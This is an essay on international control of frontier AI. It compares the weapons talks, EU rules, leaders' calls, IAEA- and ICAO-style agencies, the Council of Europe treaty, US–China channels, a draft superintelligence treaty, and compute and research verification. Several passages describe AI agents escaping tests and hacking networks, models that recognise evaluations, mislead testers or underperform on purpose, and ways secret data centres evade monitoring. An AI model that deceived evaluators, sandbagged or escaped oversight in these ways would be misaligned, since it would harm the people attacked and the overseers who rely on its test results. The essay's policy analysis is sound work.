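The negotiations take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

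Suppose that 100 of the 128 parties would accept a treaty, 25 would accept nothing stronger than a declaration, and three would accept nothing stronger than further talks. If adoption required a two-thirds vote, the treaty would pass with 78%. Under consensus, the three could block both the treaty and the declaration, leaving the others to choose between further talks and nothing. The majority could threaten to negotiate elsewhere, but the three may not mind a treaty that does not bind them.

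Similarly, on 21 November the conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners blamed Russia in particular for obstructing the talks, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV.

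The previous review conference, in 2021, also sent the subject back to the experts, and the Swiss delegation regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The new mandate at least refers to developing an instrument, but if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, a single state will again be able to block it.

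States can adopt a binding rule by consensus when none of them has a strong enough interest in blocking it. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Those lasers offered a limited military advantage, whereas the major powers expect a large one from autonomous weapons.

### What the weapons talks predict for civilian AI

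An AI treaty negotiated by consensus would probably have a similar outcome as long as the United States opposed binding global rules. Its drafters would also disagree over wording, since "within human intentions" is at least as hard to define as "meaningful human control". A delegation that wanted to delay the treaty could ask for years of work on the definition and still appear reasonable.

If consensus fails, states can still adopt a treaty by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia did not join. A vote can produce a treaty despite a few opponents, but it cannot make them join. This limit matters more for frontier AI than for most subjects, because so few countries host the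 developers.

Civilian AI also differs from weapons in ways that favour regulation. An army can use a drone without selling it abroad, but AI companies want foreign customers, so other governments can make safety a condition of access to their markets. An AI agent that escapes from a test may also harm the country that built it rather than an enemy, so even rival powers have some reason to want common rules on testing and incidents. However, frontier models are commercially valuable in a way that most weapons are not, which gives governments a reason to protect the companies that develop them.

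The UN separates civilian and military AI more sharply than developers do. The panel and the Dialogue may not consider military AI, while the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* excludes civilian systems. But a model trained to find flaws in software can serve a bank's security team or an army's hackers. If a civilian treaty exempted military work, a government could exempt a company's training run by calling it a defence project, and foreign inspectors would have little chance of verifying the claim.

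## Which body should hold the legal role

A treaty cannot bind countries that refuse to join it, so another body, or several together, may have to make the rules for frontier AI. The candidates can be compared on five criteria. The body needs the power to compel, because developers can withdraw voluntary commitments. It needs reach over the developers that matter, since a strict law in a country with no frontier developers and few customers has little effect on developers in San Francisco. It needs technical competence, or it would have to believe whatever companies told it about their models. It needs to act quickly, because developers release new models several times a year. And it needs legitimacy among those affected, including people abroad whose computers an escaped agent might attack, because governments and companies cooperate less readily with rules they had no say in.

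### The countries that host the developers

The United States and China do best on power and reach. Each can order a company on its territory to stop a training run or open its records, and can send officials to the data centre if the company refuses. The United States also has influence abroad because it controls exports of the advanced chips that American companies design. Both governments can recruit experts from their domestic AI industries.

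China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, four months after the government published a draft, while Congress has yet to pass any statute on frontier models. A law from Congress would have more legitimacy at home, since American voters can replace the people who wrote it. But neither country gives a say to a Barbadian whose bank was hacked by an American or Chinese AI agent. A country that hosts AI developers also has a reason to be lenient, because it collects the taxes and gains the military advantages while much of the harm may fall on other countries.

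### How a large market exports its rules

The EU has about 450 million potential customers but few frontier developers, of which the French company Mistral is the best known. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies that want to sell in the EU apply its rules in other markets too.

Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit from European customers. Testing a model as the EU requires costs $50 million, and maintaining a separate model for Europe would cost another $200 million. The developer therefore does best to test one model and sell it everywhere. Americans then get a tested model even though Congress never required the test.

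How far EU rules spread depends on how hard it is to treat Europeans differently. Training is so expensive that a developer rarely wants two versions of a frontier model, so requirements about the model itself tend to spread, but requirements about release dates don't. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority had raised concerns. If the EU delayed every model by three months, only Europeans would wait. The threat of exclusion from the EU market also has less force over a model that a developer keeps for its own staff, since the developer has no European sales of that model to lose.

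Rules also spread when other legislatures copy them, as Brazil did in 2018 when it based much of its data protection law on the EU's. But trading partners can resist. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. The EU also legislates slowly. The AI Act entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. And exported rules have a legitimacy problem, because an engineer in Nairobi whose product has to meet a European standard cannot vote for the European Parliament.

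### The leaders' call and the Paris Call

A group of willing states can agree faster than the whole UN, because the unwilling cannot block it. The appeal that Stubb and Støre launched in September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
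2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first demand is addressed to companies, but testing is mandatory only if a legislature or regulator requires it. The signatories could require testing in their own countries without waiting for an institution.

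Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the appeal on 21 September, along with the president of the European Commission. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, whose prime minister argued that effective safeguards require cooperation because the risks cross borders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The appeal remains open to other leaders. Without the United States and China, the signatories govern hardly any of the developers whose models they want tested. They have some influence over chip supply because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

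France stayed out of the September appeal but held its own meeting on 9 November, in Paris and by video. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reported that about 50 people took part, including leaders from Britain, Japan, Canada and Sierra Leone, the US treasury secretary, and executives of seven AI companies. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Security. Developers promised to publish the known capabilities, limitations and risks of their models, to help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to have a way to interrupt their operation. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. The signatories also agreed to put non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository. In a post that NDTV (2026) translated, Macron said "we secured commitments from everyone".

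The Paris Call is soft law, and France could not on its own carry out Macron's later idea of making market access depend on signing it. The AI Act sets common conditions for selling AI throughout the EU and largely prevents member states from adding their own, so the EU would have to amend it. A signature would also be a poor condition, since a careless developer could sign and change nothing. A legislature would do better to require something an inspector can check, such as a report from an independent evaluator. To respect trade rules against discrimination, it would have to apply the same requirement to Mistral and OpenAI.

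The condition would be more effective if several markets adopted it. A developer that refused to meet it in the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada would lose far more customers than one that refused only in France, and Washington would find it harder to single out one government for retaliation.

### How the atomic energy and aviation agencies work

A News reported that Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works with the UN. The IAEA can inspect a state only after that state accepts an inspection agreement, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires of members without nuclear weapons. The state then declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration by weighing material, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking samples. If they find a breach, the agency's board of 35 states can report it to the Security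 Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The agency itself can do little more than suspend assistance and membership rights.

Even this was a large concession by states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) says that they accepted such expensive and intrusive inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Governments that do not see AI as an unacceptable danger will probably not admit comparable inspectors.

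The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) relies on national authorities instead. Its council of member states adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. Each state applies them to its own airlines or notifies ICAO where its rules differ. ICAO audits national regulators but cannot ground an aircraft. Pressure to comply comes from other states, which need not accept a foreign airline's certificates if its home country does not meet the minimum standards. In 2021, the US aviation authority judged that Mexico's regulator did not meet them, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until 2023.

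An AI agency of this kind would audit governments rather than AI models. Each country would license its own developers, and other countries would admit their models if the home regulator had passed the audit. A small country such as Barbados could rely on the audit instead of hiring hundreds of engineers. However, the United States has no federal regulator of frontier models to audit.

Both comparisons have important limits. Nuclear inspectors track a physical material that every bomb needs, and they know roughly how much a bomb requires. AI has no equivalent except perhaps advanced chips, which have many other uses. The computation needed for a given AI capability also shrinks from year to year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't change much.

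States run or closely supervise most sensitive nuclear work, but private companies develop frontier AI. A government cannot declare a training run to an agency if no domestic law obliges the company to reveal it. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT also face the lightest inspections, because they open only the civilian facilities they choose. An AI agency would need access above all to two of them, the United States and China.

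Engineers spend years certifying an aircraft design that airlines then fly for decades, and investigators have learned from a century of crashes. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and experts do not agree on which test results would prove a model safe. An airline also has to land in a country to do business there, so refusing it permission to land is effective. But an AI agent that escapes from a test can do damage in a country where its developer sells nothing, and refusing the developer access to that country's market would not prevent this.

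An agency open to every state would have broader legitimacy than any other candidate, but would take time to create. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made inspections compulsory for most of its members, took effect in 1970.

### The Council of Europe's convention

One AI treaty already exists, a convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The treaty requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On 23 October 2026, the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government database Overheid.nl listed the EU and 20 states as signatories, including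 the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China.

Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did in May 2026, so the convention was not in force. According to Eunews, it takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. Because the EU is not a member, three member states and one other party still had to ratify, so the convention cannot take effect before 2027.

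The convention's exemptions are broad. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that the security exemption applies whatever kind of organisation carries out the activity, so it could cover a private contractor. CADE's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI* notes that research and development are also exempt, unless testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply to the attack on Hugging Face if it exposed people's private data, though this would require legal argument.

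The convention's rules on companies are also loose. Each party must address the risks that private developers create, but it can either apply the convention's principles to those developers or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles by implementing its AI Act, so a developer that already complies with the Act should notice little change. The legal expert Francesca Fanucci, quoted in SecurityWeek, found the obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them effectively.

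The convention may matter more for what governments do with AI, because its duties apply directly to public authorities. Each party must set up independent oversight of compliance, and a conference of the parties will monitor how they carry out the treaty. The EU wants 27 votes in the conference, one for each member state, according to a decision on EUR-Lex. If it got them and every current signatory joined, it would hold 27 of 47 votes. Countries outside Europe might then see the treaty as another way of exporting European rules.

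### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would reach much further, because the two countries have about 90% of the computing power that the UN's scientific panel counted in the largest AI clusters. So far they have agreed mainly to talk. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and hold a regular dialogue, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

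In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments were still setting up the channel, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Each country would use it to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. They also intended to exchange methods for testing models before release.

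Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power grid during a test. Chinese engineers would see an attack from American servers, and a call from Washington could explain the accident and help them stop it. But a government behind a deliberate attack would also call it an accident, so the caller would need records that the other side could check. A hotline between governments would also achieve nothing while only the company knew about the incident, and OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks about the hijacked German website. The investor Stephen Wu asked how the text would define an incident and who would sit at each end of the line.

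Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The word "major" leaves room for autonomous AI in many smaller actions. In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

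The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of further cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. At the regional summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said his country opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He could still accept an agreement between two governments, since that need not involve a global regulator. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

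### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose terms for such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition against building AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, and they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. They expect any partial halt to fail. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

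The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |

The ban's computation threshold is a tenth of the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in the American state laws. The ban would have prevented the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Existing models could stay in use, as Yudkowsky and Soares proposed.

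To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The chip limit would therefore make it slow for the owner of a single permitted cluster to break the ban, but the owner could cross the lower threshold before anybody noticed.

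The most controversial part of the agreement restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine its limit on computation, as they would Aguirre's. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, so after three years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what once required 2.7 × 10^25. If this continued, regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider wrong even if it were possible. Scher and colleagues would instead prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Work on narrow applications could continue.

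An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the limits and inspections. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. The phrase is broad enough to include sabotage or military force.

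In principle, this proposal does better than any other on power and reach, but it does worst on legitimacy, since two governments would decide what scientists in nearly 200 countries may study. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they consider this less dangerous than letting a few company executives control a superintelligence. They also accept that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. They therefore suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. The incident channel would fit that first stage, though neither government has described it as a step towards a halt.

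### When the limits would end

Scher and colleagues think the restrictions might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting them once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work, and once governments have strong controls on misuse and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. These conditions are hard to measure, and a government that would gain from resuming development might judge them more leniently than its rival would.

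Finke looked for guidance in earlier weapons and environmental agreements. None of those he examined specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly covered early withdrawal by individual states. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal that many other members refused to recognise.

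Finke thinks a good exit condition should track the real danger, be easy to verify, preserve states' sovereignty and have worked before. These aims conflict. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend those years preparing to race again. A condition based on progress in safety research tracks the danger better, but experts may disagree about whether developers have met it. If the limits ended after a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could deliberately cause an incident.

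Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the computing limit. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event. He based the notice period on the shortest time yet taken to build a frontier data centre, to give members time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

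A fixed term would be easier for governments to accept than a halt of unknown length, but any extension would require agreement, so a government that wanted to resume the race could end the limits by withholding its consent. Finke suggests that a designated group of signatories could decide instead. That would prevent a single government from blocking an extension, but a major power left out of the group might not join the agreement.

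### Separate laws or common rules

Those who would leave the rules to each state have good arguments. Voters differ in how much risk they will accept for cheaper medicine or faster growth. When states set their own rules, they can compare results and learn from each other's mistakes, which they could not do if all of them followed the same rule. Citizens can also vote out a national government, but not an international executive council.

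The case for common rules is that countries, like developers, have too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose a safety rule would cost the country that hosts a developer $10 billion and prevent $40 billion in expected damage, a tenth of it at home. The country would lose $6 billion by adopting the rule, although the world would gain $30 billion. Even a democratic legislature could reject it. Common rules can also save money because developers don't have to repeat nearly identical tests for every government.

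Each argument is right about a different kind of danger. A country that allows AI to screen job applicants mostly affects its own workers, so its neighbours have little reason to object. Common rules are most justified when a country's choices endanger everyone, as when it allows careless tests of hacking agents or sells a model that helps terrorists make a virus. These rules can set a minimum and leave any state free to be stricter.

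### One body or a division of labour

No candidate does well on all five criteria, but several could share the work. National and EU laws can compel developers. A club of states can agree on common tests and make passing them a condition of sale. An agency modelled on ICAO can audit national regulators. The United States and China can warn each other of emergencies and negotiate limits that neither would accept alone. The Council of Europe's convention can restrain governments' own use of AI.

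If an American developer's AI agents broke into a hospital network in Kenya, a federal statute would require the company to report the attack to an American regulator, which would inform Kenya and the agency. The agency would warn other countries about the fault. Kenya could suspend the company's services until an independent evaluator confirmed that the fault was fixed, and the hospital could sue for damages.

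Congress has not passed that federal statute. California requires developers to report some serious incidents to state officials, but its law does not require them to tell Kenya. Other governments can put pressure on American developers through their markets, but if they ordered an inspection in San Francisco, they could not be confident that the company would comply. A division of labour is therefore more realistic than a single world regulator, but it still depends on legislation in the United States and China.

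As of December 2026, the six candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Power to compel | Reach over developers | Technical competence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature of a host country | Strong at home | Its own developers, and some others through chip exports | Can recruit from the industry | Fast in China, slow in Congress | Depends on elections at home, weak abroad |
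| EU | Strong within its market | Developers that sell there, less before release | Growing, but short of staff | Slow to pass laws, faster to adjust thresholds | Good in the EU, weak elsewhere |
| UN-linked agency | None without a treaty or national laws | Only where governments admit it | Would have to build it | Years to create | Broadest |
| Club of willing states | Only through members' own laws | Through members' markets | Good where members have testing institutes | Fairly fast | Limited to members |
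| US–China agreement | Strong if both enforce it at home | Nearly all frontier developers | High | Fast if both leaders want it | Weak in other countries |
| Council of Europe convention | Weak, and not yet in force | Excludes China, and the US has not ratified | Relies on its parties | Slow | Moderate, mostly European |

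## How far legal control can reach

The United States and China could enforce a joint limit on AI only if each could find out what developers in the other country were doing. Monitoring developers at home is easier for national regulators, but still difficult. Any solution depends partly on what inspectors can physically observe.

### Chips and data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of a limit on computing power into three tasks: tracking new AI chips, making sure known data centres do only permitted work, and finding undeclared data centres. They consider the first two feasible. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, and only three firms supply the fast memory those chips need, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. If inspectors could not tell what a known data centre was doing, they could cut its power.

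Chips already in circulation are harder to find. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres they have identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters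 and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads.

A building too small for satellites to pick out can still do enough training to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would take about 116 days. The satellite findings also apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater data centers would be.

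Governments could make detection easier by acting before the chips spread. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes that new chips should have to report their location securely to work, and that small customers should rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data going in and out of data centres that owners have declared, without both sides having to trust the same processor, but it does not address undeclared data centres.

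### Research that leaves few traces

Limits on chips become less effective if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research. Scher, like Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. He considers what makes research visible, then lists 28 ways to check on it or prevent it. He ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits and did not test any of them.

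| Target | Methods listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, short-notice inspections, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new techniques, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
| Spread of know-how and models | 3 | Securing algorithms, preventing the development of models that can do AI research |

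Small experiments are the main weakness in legal control. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas worked at scale. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run, the group could not test its ideas in a monitored data centre without revealing them.

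Several of the methods have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that a state may not refuse, but no state has ever requested one, and a power that is never used may not deter anybody.

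Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would grow by about 6% a year at the middle of that range instead of tripling each year, and a limit on computation would last much longer. But he calls his estimate speculative, and it assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project will need only chips and a capable model.

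He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure whether governments could verify a research ban. He also warns that they could use the same methods for political repression. Inspectors who read researchers' code and messages to find banned experiments would see a lot of unrelated information too.

### Thresholds that age

Even if inspectors could see every chip, a fixed compute threshold would go out of date as the computation needed for a given capability falls. Researchers disagree about how fast it falls. A 2024 study found that it fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is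 between 2 and 50.

The table applies three of these rates to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. Its last column uses 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Annual fall | Computation needed after three years | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | About 20 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | About nine months |
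| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | About five weeks |
| Tenfold | 10^22 FLOP | About a week |

Estimates are higher still for developers catching up with a capability others already have. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At the 60-fold rate, 16 chips would need less than an hour after three years, an implausible result that is a good reason not to extend the rate that far.

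Epoch AI explains why the published figures range from 1.1 to 300. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and models soon get nearly perfect scores on the benchmarks that researchers would need for a long comparison. Some of the gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the training computation. This helps regulators somewhat, because a developer cannot distil a capability until somebody has built a larger model that has it, so a limit on the first large training run also delays the smaller models distilled from it.

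Small clusters may also benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements help mainly in large training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain an earlier study estimated. But the 2025 paper extrapolates its figures for large runs from much smaller experiments.

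*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can also make a model more capable after its initial training, by letting it work longer on each problem or by adapting it with further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold rules it reviewed imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model.

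The obvious remedy is to update the threshold, which the European Commission can do without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on a revision, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

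Legislators who want a computation threshold to cover only the few most advanced models have to raise it as developers use more computation. To cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, they have to lower it as developers need less computation to achieve that capability. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a compromise between the risk that matters and what officials can measure. A better compromise is to use computation only to decide which developers must test their models, and let the test results determine their other duties.

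### What a test can establish

A law that relies on tests can only be as effective as the tests, and two problems with them became clear in 2025 and 2026. The UN's scientific panel warned that some models can recognise a test and mislead the testers, and Scher writes that the field still lacks methods that work reliably on such models.

The other problem is that evaluators are running out of hard enough tasks. When a model completes nearly all of them, the result shows only that its ability is above the level of the hardest one. A regulator then cannot tell a model slightly over the limit from one far beyond it. Anthropic had this problem with its quick biology tests.

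Rare behaviour would be hard to find even with perfect tests. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's computers once in 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who watches it do 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no break-in. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it will break in about 100 times a day. The evaluator would need to see about 30,000 tasks without a break-in to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, and the tasks would have to resemble real use closely enough that the agent treated them the same way.

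Tests are much better at establishing danger than safety. A model that designs a pathogen in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been prompted badly or may have deliberately underperformed. A legislature can therefore let a bad result block a release, but require more than a good result to permit one. It can also require developers to monitor agents in ordinary use and give evaluators the records. Agents perform far more tasks in ordinary use than in tests, and there is no examiner for them to recognise.

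### Models that nobody can recall

An order to withdraw an open-weight model cannot reach the copies people have already downloaded. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so people can run it on hardware far too small for satellites to detect.

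Deletion is hard to prove even if the developer never released the model, because training spreads copies across many chips and engineers save intermediate versions in case something goes wrong. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that ordered a company to destroy a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone.

Open-weight models appear to trail the best closed ones by months. Scher estimates that the knowledge available to the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones, which is also a rough guide because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. A dangerous capability that appears in a closed model in January may therefore be available to anyone by the end of the year. The first developer's report to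 a regulator is valuable partly because everyone who has to prepare can then estimate how long they have.

Law has the most effect before a model is published. In the EU, an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from testing and the other additional duties, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 explains. Evaluators should test such a model with its refusal training removed, because people who download it can remove that training cheaply. After publication, a legislature can still require hosting sites to take the files down and large cloud companies not to run them, which would keep the model from casual users. To guard against determined users, the legislature has to protect their potential targets instead, for example by making laboratories screen orders for synthetic genes.

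Open releases are harder to decide on than other releases because the regulator cannot correct a mistaken approval. A mistaken refusal also does harm, because independent researchers lose a model they could have studied and small companies remain dependent on a few large ones.

### Developers, servers and victims in different countries

A country can pass a law about conduct abroad, but its police cannot search a foreign office without the other country's consent. Suppose a firm in Singapore uses a Chinese open-weight model to run an AI agent on rented servers in Malaysia, and the agent steals money from a bank in Chile. Chilean prosecutors would have to request records from Malaysia and witnesses from Singapore, and the Chinese developer may own nothing in Chile that a court could seize. The server company may have deleted the records before the requests go through.

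Governments of large markets can overcome part of this problem. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU to appoint a representative there. According to Arab48, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, including to Chinese companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests as legally binding, with possible fines for false or incomplete answers. But this pressure works only on developers that want European customers.

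The United States can also use its control over chips, though developers barred from buying them can rent access instead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that in November the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power. Smuggling is another way round the controls. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reported that Trump had ordered action against suspected illegal transfers of Nvidia chips to China for the third time that year.

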